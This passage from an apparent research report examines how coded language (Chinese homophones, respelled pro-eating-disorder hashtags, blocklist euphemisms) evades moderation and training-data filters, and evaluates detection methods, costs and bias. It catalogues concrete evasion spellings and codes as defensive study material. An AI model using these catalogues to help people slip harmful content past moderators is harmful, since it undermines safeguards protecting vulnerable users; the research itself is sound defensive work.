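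Developers can also tolerate more false alarms than a platform like Weibo can. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that blocking every homophone of every banned word would affect up to a fifth of all Weibo posts. Weibo needs people to keep posting, and it would have lost many users this way. By contrast, users don't complain when a harmless page is missing from a training corpus. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove more biology text than necessary, and a developer could consider doing the same with homophones, although this would also remove a lot of ordinary Chinese from the training data.

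Moderation also changes what reaches the filter. Suppose people write 1,000 unwanted posts, 100 of them in code, and the platform deletes 90% of the plain posts and 40% of the coded ones before a crawler arrives. The developer's filter then catches 98% of the remaining plain posts and 20% of the remaining coded ones, as in the earlier example.

| | No moderation | With moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain posts that reach the filter | 900 | 90 |
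| Coded posts that reach the filter | 100 | 60 |
| Coded share | 10% | 40% |
| Overall recall | 90.2% | 66.8% |
| Posts the filter misses | 98 | about 50 |

Moderation makes the filter's recall look much worse, but it also halves the amount of unwanted text the model trains on. A developer who tested the filter on posts from a strictly moderated platform might conclude that it was failing, when the platform had already removed most of the text it would have caught. The real effect could be smaller, since plain and coded posts survived equally often on Weibo. It would reverse if strict moderation led enough people to switch from plain to coded language.

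Researchers see only some of the coded posts that people write. Zhu and colleagues could count the altered spellings that Weibo deleted, and Ji and Knight could explain the tug-of-war because someone had worked out what it meant. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 48% said they censored themselves to avoid a summons from the police, and whatever they kept to themselves can't have entered a training corpus. If a code fooled the platform, the researchers and everyone else outside the group, the post would stay in the data and look like an ordinary one, about noodles for example, and no study of censorship would count it.

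## How quickly coded vocabularies change

A developer can add a code word to a filter once someone has worked out what it means, but by then people may have moved on to another one. People who argue about this often confuse how fast a new code appears, how long it stays in use, and how soon outsiders document it. A code might appear overnight, stay in use for twenty years and be reported in a newspaper within a week. A moderator would have missed it on the first night, but a developer who trained a model a year later would have had plenty of time to learn it.

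### New words within hours

On Weibo, new codes can appear almost as soon as a story does. For *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson (2013) collected posts and comments from about 280,000 politically active users over 44 days in the spring of 2013, and identified 37 topics that suddenly became popular. Two native speakers then searched the 100 words associated with each topic for substitutes, such as "crown prince" for Xi Jinping. A substitute counted as new if people had used it no more than 100 times before the topic began. Eleven of the 37 topics had at least one new substitute.

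In the two most heavily censored topics, people were using substitutes from the start, before any sign of censorship. One was a story about President Xi and a Beijing taxi driver. At first, people used the driver's name and the phrase "Beijing taxi driver" about equally often. Ten hours after Weibo started censoring posts with the name, use of the phrase jumped and use of the name declined. Chen, Zhang and Wilson saw such a jump only once, and they acknowledge that something else may have caused it.

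Few users switched words themselves, as only about 9% wrote both the original word and the substitute during a topic. The substitute took over because people who joined the conversation later mostly chose it. A community can therefore adopt a new code in a day even if most of its members never switch words themselves.

Some of these words had little to do with evasion. In one topic that Weibo did not censor, the substitute was a new insult that people enjoyed using. Most of the text in the study came from comments, and Chen, Zhang and Wilson found no case of Weibo censoring a comment. Commenters may have used substitutes out of caution, or because the post above made the meaning obvious. A filter that can read the rest of the conversation doesn't need a dictionary to interpret a phrase like "Beijing taxi driver".

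### Respelled tags on Instagram

Forty-four days is too short to show what happens to a code later. Instagram provides a longer record. Around April 2012, it banned or restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users responded by respelling them. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found 672 variant spellings of 17 tags that Instagram had acted on, or about 40 for each tag.

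Posts that used the variants drew more likes and comments, so the variants did not reduce a post's reach within the community. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), the university's summary of the study, reports that these posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community did. This doesn't show that the ban made anyone's posts darker, because the most committed users may have been the most willing to look for a way around it.

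*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) used the same data to measure how far the spellings drifted. It counted the fewest letters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the banned tag into the variant. Going from "anorexia" to "anoreksya" takes three changes: replace x with k, insert an s, and replace i with y. The table covers variants up to four changes away. A post can count in more than one row.

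| Changes from the original tag | Different spellings | Share of posts | Common examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% | anarexia, bulimic, eatingdisorders |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% | anarexyia, thinspooo |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% | secretsociety123, thygap |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% | secret_society123, thinspooooo |

The more heavily altered spellings spread quickly. Stewart and colleagues estimated that the odds of a post containing a variant four changes away from the original spelling rose by roughly 4% a week, which compounds to between six- and eightfold over a year. The odds for variants one change away fell slightly over the same period.

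At least one variant appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but in only 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 tweets from Twitter, which did not restrict these tags. After the ban, the average share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram and did not change significantly on Twitter. The ban therefore probably caused the rise, though variants must already have been common on Instagram.

The tags were easier to filter than these figures suggest. Two of the three most common variants one change away from an original tag are "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", ordinary words that any filter for the subject would include. Many of the spellings counted as distant only add digits, underscores or extra letters. A program that removed those additions would turn "secret_society123" and "thinspooooo" back into the original tags. It would also work on many variants that nobody had posted yet, such as "thinspoooooooo".

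The researchers used rules of this kind to find the variants, searching for tags that resembled the originals. This method couldn't find codes that didn't resemble a banned tag, so 672 is a minimum, and it probably excludes the codes that are hardest to filter.

The most altered spellings came mainly from newcomers, who gradually returned to standard ones as they spent longer in the community. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged or to claim a tag of their own. Some may have been former users who came back under other names, and took more care, after Instagram closed their accounts. Whatever the reason, a developer who missed someone's early posts would have had a good chance of recognising the later ones.

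By 2018 some of these users had moved from respelling tags to avoiding hashtags and other textual clues altogether when posting this kind of content, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018). Counting spelling variants can't detect that change, and a graph of the counts would make it look as if the community had given up.

### Old codes and old blocklists

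Some codes stay usable for a long time. In *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2013) extracted the keyword lists that two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, used to censor or report messages. They downloaded the lists daily for more than a year and a half, starting in April 2011. The lists included many ways of referring to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, such as "May 35th", "March 96th" and "32x2", which equals 64. The companies were still looking for these terms more than twenty years after the massacre. The arithmetic behind them will always work, whereas "Beijing taxi driver" loses its second meaning once people forget the story.

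A blocklist is a poor guide to how long a code stays in use, because companies change their lists for many other reasons. Crandall and colleagues compared the first version of each list, A, with the last version, B, using the Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in either A or B)

The similarity score is 1 if the earlier and later versions of a keyword list are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Most of the lists scored 0.09 or less after under two years, partly because Sina UC had cut four of its five lists to a single keyword, in effect switching off the censorship of messages. Cutting a list of 50 words to just one of them gives a score of 1/50, or 0.02, even if nobody has invented a new code. Sina UC's fifth list, which controlled usernames, stayed in use and scored 0.76. Two of TOM-Skype's lists still had hundreds of keywords at the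 end and scored below 0.1, so their contents did change, but the additions included names and places from the news as well as codes.

A company may also move a word to another list. In April 2011 TOM-Skype removed 69 terms related to pro-democracy rallies from one censorship list. Three weeks later it added 75 to a list used only for surveillance. Someone who followed only the censorship list might have concluded that people had stopped using the terms.

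Search results on Weibo were just as changeable. Jason Ng (2013), in *Visualizing Changes in Censorship*, ran 3,311 of the chat programs' keywords through Weibo's search four times between June and August 2013. In the three and a half weeks between the second and third tests, Weibo unblocked 46 of the keywords and newly blocked only a few. Sellers probably used the phrase "wholesale ketamine", written with the slang term "K powder", throughout the testing period, but Weibo blocked it in the first two tests, returned 159,194 results for it in the third and returned none in the fourth.

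Outdated codes can also help an outsider find current ones. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) reports that Weibo was blocking searches for 党产共, "Communist Party" (共产党) written backwards, in April 2011 but had stopped by October. The researchers searched for such outdated codes and chose 25 users whose posts stood out as sensitive. They then added people whom those users often reposted, keeping those whose posts Weibo deleted. After 15 days, they had a group of about 3,500 users whose deletions they tracked. The deleted posts contained several new spellings. A developer could similarly start from an old drug code and look at what else the people who used it were writing.

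### How long outsiders take

Censors are outsiders with a strong reason to hurry, so their delays give some idea of how quickly anyone can notice a new code. The chat programs' delays varied enormously:

| Event | Date | Related keywords added to TOM-Skype | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media report arrests of members of a banned church | 19 December 2012 | 19 December 2012 | None |
| An official's son dies in a Ferrari crash | 18 March 2012 | 21 March 2012 | 3 days |
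| A Tibetan monk sets himself on fire | 14 March 2012 | 21 March 2012 | 7 days |
| Two trains collide near Wenzhou | 23 July 2011 | 21 March 2012 | 8 months |

TOM-Skype made three of these four additions on the same day, so the delays partly reflect when it updated its lists. It added the terms about the train crash only after the vice-premier responsible for transport had won a politically important new post. Crandall and colleagues suggest that the promotion may have made the old controversy sensitive again. An eight-month delay therefore doesn't mean that the company took eight months to understand the words.

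Even keyword lists that are updated often can be slow to add a sensitive name. According to Lantern, a site that summarises censorship research, one keyword list on the live-streaming app YY received 21 updates between February and May 2015, and the rival app 9158 received eight. But 9158 didn't add the name of Zhou Yongkang, the politician whom Weibo users called "Master Kang", until more than a month after he was indicted for corruption.

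The lists also overlap very little. TOM-Skype and Sina UC had 4,256 different keywords between them, but only 138 (3.2%) were on both programs' lists. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) also found that three live-streaming apps censored unevenly. A developer who copied one company's list would miss most of the keywords on the others, but combining the lists is fairly easy. The Open Technology Fund reports that the live-streaming study found 19,464 different keywords between February 2015 and October 2016, and that the researchers published them all.

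A keyword list shows that a censor objected to a word but doesn't necessarily explain the word. A developer would often also want a gloss, a plain-language explanation of what a coded expression means. Researchers have taken months to years to publish glosses. Chen, Zhang and Wilson presented their account of the Weibo substitutes in October 2013, about five months after they finished collecting posts. Chancellor and colleagues' study of the Instagram tags appeared almost four years after the ban. Users and journalists can be much faster, and the website China Digital Times was already keeping an up-to-date list of words that Weibo wouldn't let people search for.

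Governments may speed up both the documentation of codes and the invention of new ones. In 2024 China's internet regulator began a campaign against homophones and irregular language online. Platforms that enforce such a rule need to know which expressions it covers, so they have a reason to compile longer lists. But users also have a reason to invent expressions that aren't on those lists, as Instagram's users did in 2012. Showing which effect is larger would require counts from before and after the campaign, like those from Instagram.

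### Reading old text with hindsight

A live moderator has to recognise a code while people are still reading the posts. If Weibo works out a new spelling three weeks late, most of the intended readers have already seen the posts. A developer filtering training data can work out the code weeks or even three years late and still remove every post in the corpus that uses it, as long as the model hasn't been trained yet.

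Weibo's censors ran the same kind of search, and it worked well. Some of the "Celestial Empire" posts they deleted in August 2012 were several weeks old. A month earlier, they had searched for "37 people", probably a reference to an early death toll from the Beijing rainstorm. Zhu and colleagues found that Weibo deleted 44 posts containing the phrase in five minutes, although different users had written them two to five days before. People had had days to read the posts, so for the censors this was a partial success at best. A developer who ran the same search before training would have kept all of these posts out of the training data.

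A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that a corpus contains the same amount of text from each of the past 120 months, and that someone documents every code within 6 months of its first use. The developer compiles a list of documented codes on the day the corpus ends. Every code that appeared more than 6 months before that day is on the list. Text written more than 6 months before that day can't contain any of the newer codes, because nobody had invented them. Only the last 6 months of text can therefore contain an undocumented code, and they make up

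6 / 120 = 5%

of the corpus. If codes take L months to document and the corpus covers N months, the largest possible share is L/N.

The true share would be lower than 5%, because people also write in plain words and older codes during those last 6 months. The developer can reduce it further by waiting to compile the list. A list compiled 3 months after the corpus ends leaves at most 3 months of text exposed, or 2.5%, and one compiled 6 months after leaves none. Moderators can't wait in this way because they check new posts, any of which might contain a code that nobody has documented yet.

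The calculation depends on generous assumptions. One is that the text is spread evenly over time, whereas web text is skewed towards recent years. If the amount of text doubled every two years, the last 6 months would contain about 16% of a ten-year corpus instead of 5%. Codes may also take longer than 6 months to document, and developers may reuse a word list for several training runs without updating it. If the list is two years old when the corpus ends, the exposed period grows from 6 months to 30 months.

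Some codes are never documented. A small group can make up its own names for things, and outsiders may never learn them if nobody leaves or gets caught. If a fifth of coded text uses such names and the rest follows the same pattern as before, the exposed share is 20% + (80% × 5%), or 24%, even with an evenly spread corpus.

The next table gives the largest share of coded text that could use codes missing from the developer's list, assuming that coded text made up a constant share of all text throughout the ten years.

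| Assumption | Text spread evenly | Text doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| New list, codes documented after 6 months | 5% | 16% |
| New list, codes documented after 24 months | 20% | 52% |
| Two-year-old list, codes documented after 6 months | 25% | 60% |
| New list, a fifth of coded text never documented, the rest after 6 months | 24% | 33% |

An old list is the biggest problem here, but also the easiest to fix. Compiling a new list of codes costs very little compared with training a model, and the developer can use it to recheck text that earlier filters passed. Slow documentation is harder to fix, because the developer has to wait longer or pay people to study the communities. Waiting doesn't help with codes that nobody ever documents. With an evenly spread corpus, a 6-month wait would lower the last figure only from 24% to 20%.

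The estimate of a fifth may be too pessimistic for large public platforms, because popular codes attract attention. Zhu and colleagues infer from the pattern of deletions that Weibo gave low priority to a new expression between two friends and started deleting it once it spread. If other outsiders also notice codes as they spread, they will mostly miss rare ones, and the documented codes will make up a larger share of coded text than of all codes. This is less reassuring for a closed forum with a shared private vocabulary, because its codes could be rare on the web and still appear in every thread that a developer would want to remove.

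A developer who has learned what "fish" means in a card room still needs a program that can tell whether a document uses the word to talk about poker or food. Documents that explain a code may also end up in the training data, where they could teach it to the model.

The newest text may also matter out of proportion to its share of the corpus. In illegal trade, an eight-year-old post about where to buy is probably worthless, so most of the useful information could be in posts from the last few months, where the codes are newest. A method for making a drug doesn't expire in the same way. If someone described it in code eight years ago and an ex-member explained the code a year later, the developer has had seven years to use that explanation to find the post.

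## Whether automated filters can recognise coded text

A program can tell whether "fish" means a poker player or food only from the surrounding words. Those words often reveal a code because the ordinary meaning doesn't fit them, as in a sentence where a fish calls a large bet with a pair of threes.

### Filling in the blank

An early method built on this idea comes from Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. They searched forum posts for slang about drugs, weapons and sex, starting from a list of plain names. Most of the work fell to BERT, a small language model that guesses missing words. On a forum whose members write "dinner" when they mean poker, the method would go like this:

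1. Train BERT further on the forum's posts, so that it learns how members write.
2. Collect every sentence that contains a plain name, such as "poker", and replace the name with a blank.
3. Have BERT fill each blank. If none of its top five guesses is on the list of plain names, discard the sentence. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" would go, because almost anything could be missing.
4. For each remaining sentence m, record the probability h(c, m) that BERT gives to every word c in its vocabulary.
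5. Add up each word's probabilities over all the sentences, w(c) = Σ h(c, m), and rank the words by their totals.

With invented figures, two sentences might give:

| Sentence | "poker" | "cards" | "dinner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I lost two hundred at ___ last night | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The buy-in for ___ is fifty this week | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A model not trained on this forum would give "dinner" almost no probability in the second sentence. BERT gives it 0.09 because it was trained on members' posts like "the buy-in for dinner is fifty". A moderator reading down the ranking would find "dinner" not far below the plain words and could check how members use it.

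Of the top 20 candidates for each topic on the real forums, 45% were known euphemisms for drugs, 45% for weapons and 40% for sex. In the top 100, the shares fell to 36%, 20% and 19%. The true figures are probably a little higher, because the answer lists were incomplete. When the researchers rechecked ten drug candidates they had counted as wrong, five turned out to be correct.

Working out what a word meant was harder. A second program blanked out the suspected euphemism wherever it appeared, dropped sentences that seemed unrelated to the subject, and predicted which plain name belonged in each remaining sentence. The most common prediction was right for only 20% of the drug euphemisms, though picking at random among the 33 drug names would be right about 3% of the time.

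An older system, which Yuan and colleagues described in "Reading Thieves' Cant" (2018), compared how people used a word on criminal forums with how they used it on Reddit and Wikipedia. A big difference suggested a hidden meaning. Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce the system's published results, even after writing to Yuan's team several times. In their own test, none of the system's top 20 candidate drug terms was correct.

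Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, but the fill-in-the-blank method has a weakness that is still relevant. It learns from sentences that use the plain name, so if every poultry keeper on a forum writes "Geordie cough" instead of "Newcastle disease", it has nothing to blank out. The method also did much worse on racial slurs, which people use loosely and interchangeably. The researchers had no data from people who used euphemisms only to escape detection.

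A training filter needs to recognise the general subject that a code hides. If it can tell that "dinner" means some kind of gambling, it can remove the page without identifying the game. Detecting that a text is coded isn't enough, because some harmless writing, such as restaurant reviews, is coded too. Most recent tests measure either whether a model notices a code or whether it can decode one, and a filter's task is somewhere between the two.

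### Current models on restaurant reviews

The best test of whether models notice codes in real text uses the Chinese restaurant reviews in CodedLang. Wan and colleagues gave five language models a definition of coded language and some examples, then asked whether each review contained coded language. Of the 7,744 reviews, 900 (about 12%) were coded, compared with 0.35% in their hand-checked sample of ordinary reviews. The last column of the table gives each model's estimated precision at the 0.35% rate, assuming the model would wrongly flag the same share of uncoded reviews as it did in the test.

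| Model | Recall | Precision in the test | Estimated precision if 0.35% are coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% | 67% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 80% | 10% |

Gemini's recall of 92% is good news for filtering, and none of these models is the newest of its kind. But coded reviews are rare. In 100,000 ordinary reviews, Gemini would correctly flag 322 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 5,900 uncoded ones. The number of false alarms might be lower in practice, because the test included many uncoded reviews that a word search had picked out as suspicious. Still, a developer who deleted everything Gemini flagged would mostly be deleting uncoded reviews.

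Wan and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of code. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on whole-sentence ciphers, with an F1 score of 0.74. It scored 0.59 on homophones that make no literal sense, like "grey often", and 0.47 on those that form a real phrase, like "fried chicken". An odd phrase seems to help a model notice a code.

To test whether the models understood the reviews, the researchers had them guess how many stars each reviewer had given. GPT-5-mini's average squared error was 0.52 on uncoded reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. Replacing the codes with their plain meanings lowered the error on coded reviews to 0.55, so the codes had caused most of the difference. Replacing each code with a blank also lowered it slightly, to 0.65. The coded words therefore helped the model no more than blanks did on this task, and it relied mostly on the rest of the review. Decoding did not help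 DeepSeek-V3.2, whose error was about 0.8 either way.

### Disguised abuse

For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones or emoji. They scored detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences. On the homophones, a word list's score fell from 0.300 to 0.003. Its original score was low partly because the researchers had favoured harmless sentences that contained swear words. The score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, fell only from 0.796 to 0.727.

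Some of GPT-4o's answers were correct for the wrong reason. In one case it correctly labelled a sentence offensive, but it misread a homophone as a reference to domestic violence. The writer was saying that he had reported someone and told her off.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested nine models on about 2,500 toxic sentences, using eight kinds of disguise. Homophones were among the hardest to detect. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o caught 81% of the original sentences and 49% of those with homophones. With instructions in English, it caught only 21% of the homophone versions, so a developer who writes an English prompt for a multilingual corpus could miss many more disguised sentences without noticing. Alibaba's Qwen-turbo did best on homophones, catching 68%.

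They then tried to improve the weaker models with a few examples. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on three of the disguises.

| | Split characters caught | Initials caught | Emoji caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59% | 51% | 73% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87% | 92% | 88% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | 98% | 99% | 95% | 30.6% |

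Fine-tuning on ten examples produced a model that flagged nearly a third of harmless text. For example, it flagged a post admiring someone who ran five kilometres a day, because the writer had joked in emoji that his own leg would break. Putting the examples in the prompt instead appeared to work far better, but native speakers who read the models' explanations found that the models often misread the disguised words under either method, with error rates between 30% and 74%. The models may simply have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse. The false-alarm test would not have revealed this, because it used ordinary harmless sentences rather than playfully misspelled ones.

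More recent models have this difficulty too, though perhaps less of it. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on Chinese text with altered character shapes. Some versions split a character into its parts, and others swapped the parts for lookalike symbols from other scripts. People shown an altered character on its own could identify the original 99% of the time. The models' rate of missed abuse rose by 6.1 percentage points on average, and by 12.5 points when the whole text was altered. Their rate of false alarms rose by 4.7 points.

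The models also often judged a text differently after it was altered. They repeated only 76% of the judgements they had originally got right, but accuracy fell by just 5 points overall because many wrong judgements became right. Altering only the words that made a text abusive changed more of the correct judgements than altering only the words around them, but even the second alteration changed nearly a fifth. Warning the models that someone might have disguised the text hardly helped, raising the share of correct judgements they kept by one or two points in most settings.

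Wang and colleagues had each model transcribe the characters, then state the intended message, then give its verdict, so they could find where each answer first went wrong. Depending on how strictly they marked, between 17% and 34% of answers failed at reading the characters and another 10% to 15% at recovering the message. In 27% to 39%, the model had the message roughly right but its verdict differed from the human label. People also disagreed about the labels quite often, so better decoding could fix only part of the problem.

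English codes are hard to recognise for a different reason. Their spelling may be normal, as with the invented code words that Fillies and colleagues tested. Dog whistles are even harder. Kruk and colleagues (2024) treat recognising them as deciding which sense of a word a speaker means, but a filter that sees one page without knowing who wrote it may not have enough information to decide, however good the model is.

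### The price of reading everything

Large models clearly do better than word lists, so a developer might want one to read the whole corpus. The cost depends on a few assumptions:

- The corpus has 24 trillion tokens, about as many as Reflection AI used for Beam, and the filter reads each one once.
- A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads.
- An H100 chip manages 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.
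- An hour on the chip costs $4, roughly what Maiwald and colleagues' 2026 figures imply.
- For the word list, a token takes up four bytes, and one ordinary processor core searches 10 megabytes a second at 5 cents an hour.

| Filter | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | About 2,700 core-hours | About $130 |
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | About 13,000 H100-hours | About $53,000 |
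| A 9-billion-parameter model | 300,000 H100-hours | $1.2 million |
| A 32-billion-parameter model | About 1.1 million H100-hours | $4.3 million |

A developer who paid another company $1 per million tokens to run a stronger model would spend $24 million, plus the cost of the instructions sent with each document and the model's answers.

These figures are closer to a minimum than a forecast, because real software often leaves a chip idle while it waits for data. The *Deep Ignorance* filtering run took about 2,900 H100-hours for 550 billion tokens of training data, even though its classifier read only about a tenth of the documents. At the same rate, filtering 24 trillion tokens would cost about $500,000.

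Whether $4.3 million is too much depends on the model being trained. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if the filter has M parameters and the new model uses N parameters per token, filtering the training data costs

2M / 6N = M / 3N

as much as training on it. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, a 32-billion-parameter filter would cost about one and a half times as much as the training itself. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, it would add about 11%. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, call it prohibitively expensive to run even a 9-billion-parameter model, with the extra machinery they used for labelling, over a full corpus. That was true for them, since their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. The biggest companies could probably afford it for a serious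 hazard.

A two-stage filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would save money. If 1% of the corpus went to the 32-billion-parameter model, the second stage would cost only $43,000. But a word list would never send the "Geordie cough" page to the large model, so the developer has to find another way to choose which pages go there.

### Remedies that cost less

A program can search for Chinese homophones by sound. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a method that needs no extra training. It links characters that sound alike to find strings that might stand for a word on a list of abusive terms, then uses a language model to check from the context which matches are real. The same approach would work on "river crab", using the model to check whether "crab" or "harmonious" fits the rest of the post better. Most words don't sound like anything on the list, so checking only the matches takes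 much less computation than having a large model read everything.

Simply giving a model the pronunciation is less reliable. Xiao and colleagues added pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, to their disguised sentences, which made the smaller open models perform worse. GPT-4o's score on homophones rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions, but its score on undisguised text fell from 0.796 to 0.763. Pronunciation also doesn't help with codes based on meaning, such as those in the tug-of-war story.

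Looking a term up on the web can help a filter recognise some coded language. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, looked for pornographic and gambling terms in the vocabularies of language models. Many looked innocent, such as "green grass", which is the name of a pornographic app. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 3,900 hand-sorted terms, holding back a fifth for checking, and gave it the top ten Google results for each term.

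Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate this detector was, but it seems to have raised a fair number of false alarms. For example, it classified the Chinese for "sexual disease" as adult content and the name of a mainstream video site as a polluted term. The method is affordable because it looks up each term only once. If a search costs one cent, checking 28,000 terms costs $280, while running one search for each of Beam's 97 billion documents would cost nearly a billion dollars. The method also depends on someone having used the term publicly. A search for the private vocabulary of a closed forum would return pages about something else, which might lead the model to classify the word as harmless.

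A developer can also judge a whole site from a sample of its pages. Reading 20 pages of 1,000 tokens from each of a million sites would take 20 billion tokens and cost about $3,600 with the 32-billion-parameter model in the table. If a third of a forum's pages deal with the hazard and the model recognises half of those, the chance that all 20 samples look clean is (5/6)²⁰, or under 3%. Coded writing is less of an obstacle here, because the model needs to find only one careless post or one thread that gives the subject away. But on a large general site where one page in a thousand is hazardous, the sample would nearly always look clean.

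Removing whole communities also removes harmless text, however. The drug posts that Zhu and colleagues studied came from 46 Reddit forums connected with drugs and online black markets. Of the 1.27 million posts, 565,614 were from the forum about Bitcoin, which some buyers used for payment. Deleting all 46 forums would have removed a lot of ordinary talk about money. Developers could instead run the large model on every page from the sites listed as suspicious.

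The remaining option is to make the small classifier better at using context. Rathi and Radford built theirs from two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one from right to left, so each word's score depends on the text on both sides of it. This lets the classifier distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. The final version had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for the same kind of classifier built on the general-purpose ModernBERT-Large. Its training labels came from a much bigger model, which labelled only a small sample of documents.

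A developer could do the same with codes by having a large model explain the slang on a few thousand pages and training a small classifier on the results. The classifier could contain knowledge that the finished model must not, because the developer never has to release the classifier. Nobody seems to have tried this on coded hazardous text. Rathi and Radford's labels covered plainly written medicine, and their classifier's success with "virus" may not carry over to a word whose second meaning appears on only one forum. They also point out that such labels depend on having a much more capable model than the one being trained, which is harder for frontier developers to arrange.

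### What a wider net removes

All these remedies work better if the developer accepts more false alarms. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did this by setting their classifier to catch 98% of hazardous documents in testing. Its precision at that setting was 44%, so for every 1,000 hazardous documents it would remove 980, along with about 1,250 harmless ones. The test documents were mostly plain scientific texts, on which classifiers work well. Catching 98% of coded text would presumably mean removing many more harmless documents.

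Filters can also remove more harmless text from some groups than from others. Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an early web corpus whose makers deleted any page containing a word from a list of obscenities, and found that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English, compared with about 6% of those labelled as white American English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed. Some of the listed words are ordinary in one community and obscene in another, but the filter deleted pages containing them regardless of who wrote them.

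A filter for coded language could easily repeat this mistake, because dialect and slang look like code to an outsider. Even Wan and colleagues' annotators sometimes disagreed about which was which. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o flagged 81% of toxic sentences when the key words were in simplified characters, and 94% after they changed those words to traditional characters, which people in Taiwan and Hong Kong normally use. The researchers didn't run the same test on harmless sentences, so it isn't clear whether the model had become better at spotting abuse or just more likely to flag anything containing traditional characters. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm.

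People who favour aggressive filtering reply that large models can do without the lost text. Rathi and Radford argue that a strict filter removes nearly all of the unwanted subject but only part of the neighbouring ones, and that a big enough model learns the neighbouring subjects from what is left. Their experiments partly support this, though stricter filters made the models somewhat worse at everything. The argument works best for a subject like biology, where other textbooks cover the same material. It is less convincing for a dialect or a small community's way of talking, since there may be few other pages to learn it from, and a general test of ability would probably not show the loss.

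## What a model learns from text the filter missed

Some coded text will get through the filter unless a developer deletes most of the slang on the web, so it matters how much the model learns from that text. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this, which would mean training a model on hazardous text written in code, or on paraphrases that a filter misses, and then testing what it learned. The closest controlled experiment used children's stories in Spanish.

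### Hiding Spanish from a small model

Shilov and colleagues propose confining hazardous knowledge to one part of a model and then deleting that part. They wanted to know exactly how much unwanted text had got through, so they took TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, and had Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, translate it into Spanish. They then trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens in the two languages, hoping it would end up knowing English but no Spanish. Because they knew which stories were Spanish, they could leave any share of them unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed them.

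The experiment measured the model's Spanish by its loss on Spanish text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Ordinary filtering deletes the text labelled as Spanish and trains the model on the rest. The loss fell quickly once even a little Spanish got through, and the model was clearly better at Spanish when the filter caught 99% of it than when the filter caught all of it.

Part of the reason is that 1% of a big corpus is still a lot of text. The corpus contained about 720 million Spanish tokens, so the filter with 99% recall let through about 7 million. The other part is that a model learns most from the first examples it sees. It improves a great deal by learning the most common words, and after hundreds of millions of tokens it has mostly rare words left to learn. Suppose the loss is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of Spanish the model reads and the exponent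 is invented for illustration. Then a model that reads 1% of the Spanish has a loss only 1.6 times as high as one that reads all of it.

This also means that a raw loss can make a leaky filter look worse than it is. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They used Wikipedia's own topic labels, which contain real errors. An article labelled as medicine, for example, can contain a lot of biology. A weak filter that removed only the articles labelled as biology left the model about as good at biology as an unfiltered model would be after 5% of the training computation. By that measure the filter worked well, though Shilov and colleagues warn that a frontier model might learn much more from the same remaining text.

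### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, trains on the unwanted text instead of deleting it. For every batch of text, a training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which tells it how to adjust that weight to improve the model's predictions. The method controls which weights each kind of text can adjust:

1. In every layer, reserve a few weights for the target domain. For Spanish, these were 1 of 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing.
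2. When a text is labelled as belonging to the target domain, calculate all the gradients but set those for the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
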